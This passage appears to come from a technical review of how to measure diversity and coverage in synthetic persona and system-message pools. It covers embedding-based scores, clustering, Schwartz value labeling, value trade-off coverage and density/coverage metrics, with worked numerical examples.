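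On the simulated data, six measures had a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the true order on all three components, with little variation between repeated runs. None did so on Wikipedia. Mean pairwise distance was one of the six, but its average correlation fell by about half on real text. Graph Entropy was the best measure overall, averaging 0.88 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.85 for Cluster Inertia, 0.82 for Chamfer Distance and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Disparity was the hardest component to measure, and no measure responded to only one component.

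Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance and recommend the following:

| What a builder wants to measure | Recommended measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Chamfer Distance or MST Dispersion | Average distance from each text to its nearest neighbor, or total length of the shortest network connecting all texts |
| Balance | Graph Entropy | Evenness of each text's distances to all the others, added up over the pool |
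| Disparity | MST Dispersion | As above |
| No single component | Graph Entropy, then the Vendi Score | As above |

The four texts on a line show why these recommendations need care. Chamfer Distance is 0 for the two piles and 0.333 for the even spread, so it correctly ranks the even spread as more diverse. But it would also be 0 for a very varied pool in which every persona had one exact copy. MST Dispersion is 1 for both arrangements, since a line of length 1 connects the texts either way. Graph Entropy is 2.77 for the piles and 4.10 for the even spread.

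Graph Entropy has a weakness that the benchmark doesn't test. For each text, it divides the distances to all other texts by their sum, so only their relative sizes matter. Three texts that are each 0.01 apart get the same score as three that are each 1 apart. A pool of slight variations on one template could therefore score as high as a pool of unrelated people if the variations were evenly spaced. I would not use it without a second measure that responds to the size of the distances, such as the Vendi Score.

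The benchmark's evidence is also limited. In a hand check of 750 Wikipedia sentences, about 18% were not recognizably about their assigned topic, although the rate was similar across diversity levels. The sentences were 100 to 300 characters long, about the size of a short persona but shorter than many system messages. The benchmark checks only whether a measure ranks datasets correctly, so it doesn't show whether a 10% higher score reflects a meaningful difference.

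*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source tool that computes 22 embedding-based diversity measures from Python or the command line. Users can choose semantic or style embeddings or supply another model. The tool also splits long texts into chunks and combines their embeddings. This matters for system messages because many embedding models cut off text beyond a fixed length and would miss the last instructions. The tool's three default measures are the Vendi Score, Graph Entropy and mean pairwise distance. It includes the last of these because it is widely used, despite the benchmark's advice.

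Computing requirements limit which scores can be used on large pools. In the tool's tests, the Vendi Score scaled well, but DCScore and MST Dispersion ran out of memory at 100,000 items, half the size of Persona Hub's first release. One of nine researchers who tried the tool complained that its documentation gave little guidance on whether a difference between two scores was meaningful. The developers added a section on interpreting scores, but builders still have to judge what size of difference matters for their pool.

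### The embedding model determines what counts as different

An embedding-based score can only reflect differences that the embedding model captures. Su and colleagues showed this with about 800 essays written by people and about 800 written by language models on the same topics:

| Measure | Semantic, human | Semantic, model | Style, human | Style, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
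| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Graph Entropy | 5539.1 | 5538.9 | 5369.2 | 5319.6 |

The two sets look almost equally diverse with semantic embeddings, but the human essays are clearly more varied with style embeddings. Neither result is wrong, but a report that gave only one would be misleading. Scores from the two embedding models aren't comparable, so the human essays' 89.0 (semantic) and 3.3 (style) don't show that the essays vary more in meaning than in style.

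Embedding models that aim to capture the same thing can also disagree. In the EmbDivBench tests, mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model. It was reasonable on both with Qwen3, and strong on balance but weak on variety with E5. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3. If one persona pool outranks another under only one embedding model, that is weak evidence that it is more diverse.

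For pools meant to teach a model to follow different values, the main worry is that general-purpose embeddings mostly capture topic. For example, the two messages that rank freedom and safety in opposite orders have the same subject and use the same words. Many embedding models are also trained for search, where essays for and against a policy are both good results for a query about it. This training can lead the model to place opposing views near each other.

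This argument is plausible, but EmbDivBench doesn't test it, because its categories are different topics, not opposing positions on one topic. A builder can check it by writing pairs of opposite instructions and pairs of paraphrases, a few dozen of each, and comparing the similarity scores of the two sets. If the opposites are about as similar as the paraphrases, the scores can't show whether the pool covers both sides of a value conflict.

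If the swapped pair had a similarity of 0.95, the Vendi Score would count it as 1.12 messages, and Persona Hub's filter, with its cutoff of 0.9, would delete one of the two. Embedding-based scores could also overstate diversity. A thousand messages that ask for the same cautious advice on a thousand topics could score as highly diverse.

One solution is to change what the score compares. The Vendi Score accepts any similarity function that meets its mathematical condition, so a builder with value profiles could compute similarity from the value scores alone. Averaging that with a text-based similarity would capture both, as in the health and travel example. The score would then be meaningful only if the value profiles were accurate.

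### Kernel, scale and sample size

The similarity function is often called a kernel. Besides cosine similarity, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which converts a distance d into a similarity of exp(−d²/(2σ²)). The width σ sets how far apart two texts must be before they count as different, and changing it can reverse a comparison. These are the Vendi Scores for the four texts on a line:

| Width σ | Two piles (0, 0, 1, 1) | Even spread (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) |
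|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

With a narrow kernel, the evenly spread texts count as nearly four distinct texts and the piles as two. With a wide kernel, neighboring texts count as almost the same, so the piles score higher, as they do on mean pairwise distance. No width is correct in general, so a builder should choose one before comparing pools and check whether the ranking holds at a wider and a narrower width.

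Sample size has a more systematic effect. Builders often compute scores on a random sample because the full calculation is too slow, and a small sample misses rare types. Statisticians have known since the 1950s that this makes entropy estimates too low on average. For r equally common types and a large sample of n texts, the estimate is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n). With 100 types and 1,000 texts, the error is about 0.05, which lowers the effective number of types from 100 to about 95. With 10,000 texts, the effective number is about 99.5.

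Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) proved in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the Vendi Score follows the same pattern. If texts are drawn independently from one source, the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows, because a large sample is a mixture of smaller ones and the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts. On three collections of real images, the score was still climbing steeply at 20,000 images, about the largest number for which they could compute it exactly with a Gaussian kernel. They did not test text, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of data.

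Comparing a sample of 2,000 from one persona pool with a sample of 20,000 from another would therefore favor the second, even if both came from the same generator. Drawing equal-sized samples several times and averaging the scores fixes this. Farnia and colleagues did so when comparing real images with generated ones, and the real images scored higher at every sample size. Even with equal sizes, the score doesn't estimate the diversity of the whole pool, which may be much higher.

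The theorem covers only larger samples from the same source, so adding personas can still lower the score. In the earlier example, adding ten thousand software engineers lowers the Vendi Score from 100 to 1.11. Graph Entropy, MST Dispersion and the sum of pairwise distances depend more directly on pool size. They add up a quantity over texts or pairs of texts, so they grow with the pool.

Changing the weights of existing items also changes the score. Farnia and colleagues reweighted fixed sets of generated images to increase diversity, which raised the Vendi Score by between 3% and 23% for four image generators without adding any images. For a persona pool, the equivalent would be sampling underrepresented personas more often, which may be useful but adds no new kinds of people.

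### Outliers and nonsense

A text that resembles nothing else in the pool raises most diversity scores, whether it describes a rare kind of person or is a generation error. If a builder adds ten garbled strings, unrelated to the personas and to each other, to a pool of 100 identical personas, the Vendi Score rises from 1 to 1.67. At order 0.1, within the range that Pasarkar and Dieng recommend, it rises to 9.0, because low orders give more weight to rare items of any kind. Real errors may raise the score less, since an embedding model could place all garbled text in one region, but the score does not distinguish errors from useful variety.

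Some measures are especially easy to distort. The Diameter, for example, is the largest distance between any two texts, so a single outlier can determine it. The Bottleneck is the smallest distance, so one pair of copies reduces it to zero, as happened in nearly every Wikipedia test in EmbDivBench.

Friedman and Dieng say builders should pair the Vendi Score with a measure of quality. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Privasis* while generating 1.4 million synthetic records, such as medical notes and legal documents, from invented personal profiles. A language model repeatedly revised each draft, and another model call judged whether the revision was more specific and realistic. They found that repeated revision made the records converge on similar patterns, so they scored each revision on a weighted sum of the judge's preference and the change in Vendi Score when the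 revision replaced the old draft in a sample of accepted records. They kept only revisions that scored above 0.5.

The quality of the results appears to have held up. Seven annotators who didn't know the source of each text judged 113 of 128 synthetic records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 human-written ones. The same method could work for personas, with a judge that checks whether each description is coherent and specific enough to affect a response. But a judge that favors typical personas could remove unusual ones the pool needs, so someone should read a sample of the rejections.

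Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues also compared the finished records with human-written collections. Their health records had an average cosine similarity of 0.321, against 0.654 for a set of clinical notes, which they took as evidence of greater diversity. But much of the gap may arise because the synthetic set mixes medical care, mental health support and administration, while the clinical notes are a narrower type of document. Similarly, a persona pool may look more diverse than a set of real biographies because the biographies all come from one website.

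## How can clusters and value taxonomies show which regions a pool misses?

A diversity score is a single number, so it doesn't show builders what to add to a pool. To find gaps, they sort the pool's members into groups and look for small or empty ones. They can form the groups by clustering the members' embeddings, or by having a language model tag each text with labels from a fixed list. Clustering finds only groups that already exist in the pool, so it can reveal sparse regions but not absent ones. A fixed list can also reveal an absent group if the list includes it.

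### Clustering the embeddings

The most common clustering method, k-means, requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centers among the embeddings, assigns each text to its nearest center, and moves each center to the average position of its texts. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Setting k to 50 produces 50 clusters from almost any pool, so the number of clusters doesn't show how diverse the pool is. The cluster sizes are more useful, since one huge cluster and 49 tiny ones suggest a lopsided pool.

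Density-based methods such as DBSCAN don't need the number of clusters. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of texts, and the algorithm builds clusters wherever at least that many texts lie within the radius of one another. It leaves isolated texts unassigned. The count still depends on the settings. Suppose eight personas lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 30 and 31:

| Radius | Minimum texts | Clusters | Unassigned personas |
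|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A builder looking for gaps in a persona pool should read the unassigned texts, which analysts often discard as noise. The two personas at 30 and 31, for example, might be the pool's only prisoners.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its cluster and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all texts. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. *PersonaEval* (2026), which simulates users to test applications, selected 50 personas for each application and clustered each set. The scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, and the clusters overlapped substantially. Even at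 0.21, a typical persona is only about a fifth closer to its own cluster than to the next one, so *PersonaEval* treats the clusters as loose thematic groups.

A good pool can have a low silhouette score, because people differ gradually on most traits and a pool that covered the whole range evenly would have no clear clusters. Distinct clusters can mean that a generator keeps producing a few stock characters. Before counting clusters, analysts can test for clumping with the Hopkins statistic, which *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses on simulated people. The statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for clumped ones.

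### Counting labels and measuring evenness

Tagging sorts texts into named groups. A language model reads each text and either picks a label from a list or writes its own. Labels the model writes itself inflate the number of groups, because "online retail" and "e-commerce" become separate industries. The 6,027 subdimensions in Lee and colleagues' Multifaceted Collection probably include many such overlaps.

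Evenness is usually the entropy of the label shares divided by the highest entropy possible with that many labels. This ratio, called normalized entropy, is 1 if every label is equally common and 0 if one label holds everything. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* reports it for a corpus of 1,031,732 tagged personas. Raising 2 to the entropy gives an effective number of labels, which is easier to interpret:

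| Attribute | Labels | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of labels | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 511 | 3.37 | 10.3 | 0.37 |
| Market | 4 | 1.15 | 2.2 | 0.58 |
| Gender | 3 | 1.15 | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| Search intent | 3 | 0.91 | 1.9 | 0.57 |

The corpus covers 511 industries but is about as varied as one with ten equally common industries. Three industries account for 60.2% of the personas, and fifteen account for 94.9%. A random sample of 1,000 personas would contain about 51 from the other 496 industries, so it would miss at least about 440 of them. The paper recommends sampling within each industry instead.

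Market and gender have the same entropy but different normalized scores because there are four markets and three genders. Adding a fifth market with no personas would lower the market score from 0.58 to 0.50, even though the pool would be unchanged. Normalized entropy is therefore comparable only between pools that use the same list of categories. Finding an industry with no personas at all requires an outside list, such as a government classification of occupations, because a list compiled from the pool's own labels would omit that industry.

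### Measuring empty space directly

Paglieri and colleagues choose the axes on which personas should vary, place each persona along them, and scatter random points through the space. Coverage is the share of points within a set radius of at least one persona, so measuring it requires no clusters or labels. They also measure the volume of the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses every persona.

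The four texts on a line from the discussion of embeddings show how the radius affects the result:

| Measure | Two piles (0, 0, 1, 1) | Even spread (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, radius 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Coverage, radius 1/6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Coverage, radius 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Length of the convex hull | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Another method samples points across the space and checks whether a persona lies within a set radius of each one. Unlike clustering, it can find regions with no personas. But it only finds gaps along the chosen axes, so a pool with no religious people can still score 1 if religiosity isn't one of them. A large enough radius also makes any pool look complete. The convex hull counts empty space in its middle as covered, and Paglieri and colleagues warn that a few extreme outliers can inflate it.

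### Schwartz's map of values

Many researchers who study values in language models use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. It treats values as broad goals that guide people across situations, and it describes what people care about without ranking the values morally. The original version has ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The refined version splits some of these and adds others, for a total of 19.

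Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighboring values have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle has four larger groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence:

| Group | Refined values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources |
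| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity |
| Self-transcendence | Tolerance, preservation of nature, universal concern, caring, dependability |
| On a boundary between groups | Hedonism, face (protecting one's public image), humility |

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) turns the circle into similarity scores by spacing 20 values 18 degrees apart and taking the cosine of the angle between each pair. Neighbors score 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart score 0, and opposites score −1. These scores don't suit the Vendi Score, which would count opposite values as duplicates, but they can help a builder decide which combinations of values to include in a pool.

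### Labeling a text with values

People get value scores by answering a questionnaire. Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), for example, describes a person and asks respondents how similar that person is to them. A persona or system message can't fill in a questionnaire, so developers usually have a language model judge which values the text expresses.

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses a model to score each text from 1 to 5 on each of the ten values. A score of 1 means that the text opposes the value, 2 that the value is absent, 3 that the text mentions the value without giving it an important role, and 4 that the value helps shape the text. Only scores of 4 or more become labels. Expert psychologists then checked 3,000 items, 300 for each value. With this cutoff, a text that attacks tradition gets no tradition label, just like a text that never mentions it. A builder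 who wants personas on both sides of a value should keep scores of 1 as a separate label.

Taking a majority vote among several models can reduce labeling mistakes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) had five models label each item of the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, and kept the labels that a majority chose. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh took a majority vote among three models, which scored each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. Voting removes errors that only one model makes, but not those that most of the models make. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini) all come from OpenAI and may well make similar mistakes.

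### Balance across the ten values

With labels in place, a builder can compare the share of texts for each value. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, reported two balance statistics for a benchmark of 520 items, each of which pairs a realistic user query with a response. One is the standard deviation of the ten shares. The other is the imbalance ratio, or the largest share divided by the smallest:

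| Dataset | Standard deviation of shares | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Value Portrait | 0.042 | 3.69 |
| ValueNet | 0.077 | 9.76 |
| ValueFULCRA | 0.079 | 18.40 |

An even split gives each value a share of 0.10, so a standard deviation of 0.042 still indicates a fairly uneven split. ValueNet and ValueFULCRA have nearly the same standard deviation, but ValueFULCRA's imbalance ratio is almost twice as high. The ratio depends only on the most and least common values, so it is more sensitive to a single rare value. If a value has no items, the ratio is infinite, while the standard deviation could stay modest. Builders should report all ten shares in a short table.

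Han, Choi and colleagues also had a language model sort their 104 queries into 30 topics, allowing more than one topic per query. The queries were concentrated in personal development, relationships and ethics, with few on technology. That skew suits a benchmark about values, but a builder would want to know about it before training a general assistant.

### How often the labels are wrong

People often disagree about which value a text expresses. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose the most prominent of ten values in each of 1,000 Russian texts. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, of 0.582. Two language models had also jointly chosen a label for each text. Individual human judgments matched that label 78.1% of the time, and at least one of the two people agreed with it for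 95% of the texts. Both agreed with it for 611 texts, nearly all of the 624 on which they agreed with each other. So the main problem was texts that plausibly express several values, and giving these texts a single label discards information.

Agreement is lower on social media posts. In *Whose Values?* (2025), a fine-tuned GPT-4o's value ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.294 with individual people's ratings. This was 46% higher than the correlation between two people, which was therefore about 0.20. The model was also closer to the crowd's average rating than individual raters were, with a mean error of 0.763 against 1.113. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a model on 4,503 posts, with an error of 1.45 against 1.74 on a measure that gives more weight to large errors. The posts appear to come from the same annotation project,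 so the two results are not fully independent.

These results support using a language model in place of a single human rater, but an average rating can hide disagreement. A persona who "keeps the family business going" might express tradition to one reader and achievement to another.

Han, Choi and colleagues object that all these labels record the values readers perceive in a text, not the values of people who agree with it. In their method, about 46 people rate how similar each response is to their own thoughts, then fill in the PVQ. If people who care more about security identify more with a response, it counts as a security item. An item gets a label only if the correlation is above 0.3 in either direction. When they applied this test to samples from ValueNet and FULCRA, only 5% and 10% of the items, respectively, matched their original labels.

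Those percentages partly reflect a strict test, since an item with a real but weak correlation would fail. The new labels also contain errors. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond 0.3 arises by chance about 4% of the time. Testing 520 items against ten values makes 5,200 tests, so chance alone could account for around 200 of the 549 links that Han, Choi and colleagues found. For a pool of system messages, the value people perceive in a message may also be more relevant than the values of people who would agree with it, because the model has to act on what the message asks for.

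They first asked GPT-4o to write responses that each targeted a specific value, but only 11.25% of these aligned with the intended value, so they asked for five different responses per query instead. Many pools label each text with the value named in its generation prompt. This result suggests that builders should check whether the text actually expresses that value.

Labeling errors can hide a gap. Suppose a pool of 10,000 system messages contains none about dominance, but the labeling model wrongly assigns that value to 1 message in 100. The audit will report 100 dominance messages. Reading a sample from each of the smallest groups would catch the errors fairly quickly.

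### The list limits which gaps a builder can find

If every universalism message in a pool is about protecting nature, the pool covers universalism on the list of ten values, but the list of 19 shows that it has no messages about tolerance or universal concern. A longer list reveals more gaps, but it also has more boundaries for labelers to disagree about and fewer examples per label.

An audit with the usual 19 Schwartz values would never report objectivity as missing, because objectivity is not one of them. Abootorabi and colleagues use a list of 20 that adds "Universalism: Objectivity". They also use Moral Foundations Theory, which has six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. A pool could cover all of Schwartz's values without including anyone who thinks rewards should match contributions, which is the concern of proportionality.

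Schwartz's list also doesn't include preferences about how to write an answer, so Multifaceted Collection could cover much of Lee and colleagues' own hierarchy but little of Schwartz's list. Both results would be valid, but a builder should choose the list based on what the trained model is meant to learn. Auditing with two lists takes little extra work once a labeling model is running.

### Covering values and covering trade-offs

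A pool of 19 system messages can cover all 19 values in a taxonomy if each message names a different one, as in "You advise someone who values tradition". But those values form 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs, and no message in such a pool gives guidance on how to choose between the two values in a pair.

Naming a value can reasonably be read as ranking it above the others when that value is at stake. But if a user must choose between a promotion and caring for a sick parent, 17 of the 19 messages give no guidance because they name neither achievement nor caring, whereas most real people would still have a preference.

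Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) made 500 system prompts for *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* by rewording value definitions 100 times for each of five templates. Their example prompt assigns the model a single value, stimulation, and defines it. Such prompts can cover all ten original values without covering any of the 45 pairs of values, however varied their wording. Single values suited the study because it aimed to find how each value appears inside a model, and it tested conflicts separately with written dilemmas. The prompts would be inadequate for training a model to follow trade-offs between values.

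Which value a person puts first also matters. A pool that covers the pair of freedom and safety might contain only people who put freedom first. Counting each order separately gives 342 pairs.

Pair coverage can mislead too. One system message that ranks all 19 values covers all 171 pairs in one direction, and a second with the reverse ranking covers them in the other. Together they have perfect pair coverage but only two value profiles, so knowing that a persona puts freedom above safety tells you how it ranks every other pair. A builder should therefore report the number of distinct value profiles alongside pair coverage.

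A long ranking may also be hard for a model to use. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared a prompt containing a person's whole profile with one naming only the values relevant to the request, up to two to favor and up to two to play down. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between the person's values and those expressed in the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, alignment was 0.292 with the full profile and 0.372 with the short prompt. In a separate test, removing the values to play down reduced alignment from 0.363 to 0.295, which suggests that stating both sides of a trade-off helps.

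### A scenario set built from pairs

Poole and Jahanbakhsh designed their test requests to cover trade-offs between values. They paired values from different groups on Schwartz's circle and had a language model write first-person dilemmas for each pair, ending in an open question instead of a choice between two options. Another round of model checks removed dilemmas in which the conflict was weak or one side sounded better than the other, leaving 1,501 scenarios across 132 pairs. They describe this as 12 per pair, which would total 1,584, so the checks may have left some pairs with fewer.

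The other 39 pairs are missing, presumably because their values belong to the same group and are supposed to be compatible. But values in the same group can still conflict. Caring and universal concern both belong to self-transcendence, but caring is about people close to oneself and universal concern is about everyone, so the two conflict when someone must choose between paying a sister's rent and donating to famine relief. The scenario set can't be used to test whether a model handles this case.

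Poole and Jahanbakhsh looked for value conflicts in 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A model classified 92 as requests for personal advice, and 23 of these contained a conflict between values from different groups. That is a quarter of the advice requests but only 0.23% of all requests. The count excludes conflicts that arise in other tasks or later in a conversation, so the true share is probably higher. Still, a builder who samples ordinary requests will get very few value conflicts and will have to write them deliberately.

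### Choosing varied profiles from real people

Poole and Jahanbakhsh took their value profiles from 959 people in a nationally representative U.S. sample. Many of the profiles were similar, so they selected 152, or eight for each of the 19 values. They described each person by the 19 value scores and a measure of how much those scores varied. They tripled the weight of that measure so that the selection would include both people with a few very strong priorities and people who care about all the values roughly equally.

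They then grouped people by their highest-scoring value and used farthest-point sampling in each group, which repeatedly adds the person whose nearest already-selected profile is farthest away. This avoids near-duplicates and picks up unusual people, so it favors extremes. An average over the 152 people doesn't estimate the U.S. population average, but the selection shows which kinds of people a model serves poorly.

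The model served people differently depending on their main value. Answers matched best for people whose top value was in self-transcendence, followed by conservation, and worst for self-enhancement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement is hardest to steer toward, and suggest that models default to cautious, prosocial advice. These are some of the alignment scores from a second test with the model Qwen3-8B, where "trained" means the short prompt plus a small add-on trained for each relevant value:

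| Person's top value | No personalization | Full profile | Short prompt | Short prompt, trained | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Resources | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Tradition | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Caring | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Universal concern | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

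The final scores support the ranking, but the total gains don't. The total gain averages 0.52 over the three self-enhancement values and 0.48 over the five self-transcendence values. Self-enhancement profiles end lower because they start lower. By this measure, the trained Qwen model was about as steerable toward dominance as toward universal concern. With only a full profile in the prompt, dominance clearly lagged, gaining 0.21 against 0.35 for universal concern.

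A language model rated the values in these answers. In a separate study with 51 participants, the short prompt raised people's ratings of the targeted values only slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. Ratings of other values barely changed, so the effect was specific to the targeted values. The participants did not rate the trained version for values, and its effect may be larger.

### Checking that values survive generation

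A pool can start from a good spread of real values and lose it when a language model turns the values into text. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested for this loss in *PLURAL*, a preference dataset based on the Integrated Values Survey. Its first release draws on 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. For each respondent and each group of related survey questions, a language model wrote five scenarios, each with one response that fits the person's answers and one that contradicts them.

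The choice of survey questions limited the dataset's coverage. The researchers kept 41 of the 59 question groups, those about how people ought to behave, and removed those about facts or personal practices, such as religious attendance. Two coders agreed on 79.7% of these classifications.

Agarwal and colleagues first checked for template collapse, in which similar respondents all receive the same scenario. They grouped respondents with similar demographics and values and compared every pair of questions within each group. Of 150,070 pairs, 3.3% had a cosine similarity above 0.75. To justify this cutoff, they show two questions about family and military service in Zimbabwe that have a similarity of exactly 0.75 and share a theme but differ in their details.

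This is good evidence against widespread copying, but a small share of pairs can involve a larger share of texts. One hundred questions form 4,950 pairs, and 3.3% of those is about 163. A clump of 18 near-identical questions would account for 153 of them. The check also compares questions only within groups, so it would miss a scenario that recurs across groups, such as for an elderly Japanese man and a young Brazilian woman. Counting how many questions have at least one close neighbor anywhere in the dataset would address both problems.

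They next compared the spread of values within five countries before and after generation. For each respondent, they averaged the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. Embeddings tend to capture topic more than values, and this is a good way to address that because it removes much of the scenario's topic and leaves the direction of the preference. They then measured the distances between respondents from the same country, both in the original survey answers and in the generated data, and rescaled each set by its average. The two distributions differed by an average of 0.051, or about 5% of a typical distance.

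That shows a similar amount of spread, but not that the same respondents are far apart. If generation had shuffled the respondents' values among them, the distribution of distances would be unchanged. Random differences between scenarios could also create spread unrelated to values. A stronger test would compare the distance between each pair of respondents before and after generation.

The generated data mostly preserved the differences between countries. A simple classifier could identify which of the five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated data, compared with 20% by guessing. In a hand check of 50 examples, 98% expressed values that matched the survey answers.

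Agarwal and colleagues also compared their method with Persona Hub for India. A search for "india" found only about 1,300 personas in Persona Hub. This is a rough measure of coverage, since it misses a cardiologist in Mumbai and could match a farmer in Indiana, but the number is small for a pool meant to represent the world. With equal amounts of training data, PLURAL reduced models' error against India's published cultural profile by 18.1%, and Persona Hub reduced it by 7.0%. This comparison involved only one country, and the datasets differed in more than coverage, since only PLURAL's scenarios came from actual answers about values.

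Even so, the variety in the data did not fully carry over to the trained models. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the five countries and compared the models' cultural profiles with the countries' own. The countries were 0.494 apart on average and the models only 0.089, so the models retained about 18% of the variation. A different training method on the same data retained 30%, so at least part of the loss came from the training method rather than gaps in the dataset.

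## How well does a pool cover real people or the range of possible answers?

Checking a pool against a list of values or occupations reveals only gaps in the categories that the list's compiler thought to include. Builders can instead compare the pool with a sample of real people or with every answer that a questionnaire allows. They place the pool and this target in the same space and measure how much of the target lies near a member of the pool. The result depends on the distance they count as near and on how many people and personas they compare, so a coverage figure means little without those details.

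### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two measures for comparing generated images with real ones. Both use only distances, so they also work on embedded texts or questionnaire scores. Take N real people and M pool members, and draw a sphere around each real person that reaches as far as that person's k-th nearest neighbor among the other real people. Then:

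density = (1/(kM)) Σⱼ (number of spheres that contain pool member j)

coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 if sphere i contains at least one pool member, otherwise 0)

Coverage is the share of real people who have a counterpart in the pool, so it runs from 0 to 1. Density measures how much pool members concentrate where real people are common, and it can exceed 1.

Two older measures, recall and precision, handle outliers badly. Recall draws the spheres around the generated items. Nonsense items tend to lie far apart, so their spheres are large and can include real people they don't resemble. A few garbled personas could therefore raise a pool's recall. Precision counts a generated item as realistic if it falls inside any real person's sphere, and a very unusual person has an enormous sphere. An item that falls only inside that sphere adds little to density.

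Suppose four real people give answers at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some scale, and k is 1. Each person's nearest neighbor is 1 away, so the spheres run from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 1 to 3, and 2 to 4. A pool whose members all sit at 0.5 falls inside the spheres of the people at 0 and 1, so its coverage is 0.5. One extra member at 2.5 reaches the other two people:

| Pool | Coverage, k = 1 | Coverage, k = 2 | Coverage, k = 3 |
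|---|---|---|---|
| 999 members at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 999 members at 0.5 and one at 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Coverage ignores evenness, so the single member at 2.5 counts for as much as the other 999 together. Density doesn't distinguish the two pools either, since it is 2.0 for both when k is 1. When k is 3, the spheres are so wide that a thousand copies of one answer cover every real person.

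Comparing samples of equal size makes coverage somewhat sensitive to evenness again. Four members drawn at random from the second pool include the one at 2.5 only 0.4% of the time, so their coverage averages about 0.50 with k = 1. Sampling also better reflects training, where one persona in a thousand has little influence.

The measure remains lenient even then. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025) show in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* that coverage amounts to a threshold on relative frequency. Each sphere holds k real people, and a single pool member is enough to cover it. With k = 5 and equal sample sizes, a group five times too rare in the pool would still count as covered about 60% of the time. They also discuss a stricter variant that requires several pool members in each sphere.

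Fox and colleagues also prove that density approaches 1 as the samples and k grow, as long as the pool stays within the range of the real data. If a pool has twice as many people as it should from one half of the population and none from the other, density still averages out to 1. Density can therefore detect people outside the range of the real data, but it is a poor check on whether the pool has people in the right proportions.

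### The score of a perfect pool

A pool drawn from exactly the same source as the real people wouldn't usually score 1.0 on coverage. Naeem and colleagues derive the score it would get. Pick one real person and rank everyone else, real people and pool members together, by distance. If both groups come from the same source, every order is equally likely, and the person goes uncovered only if the k nearest are all real people. Hence:

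expected coverage = 1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)]

For large samples, this is close to 1 − (N/(N + M))ᵏ. It doesn't depend on the kind of data or the length of the embeddings, provided no distances are exactly tied.

| Pool size compared with the reference set | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| One tenth | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
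| Equal | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Ten times | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

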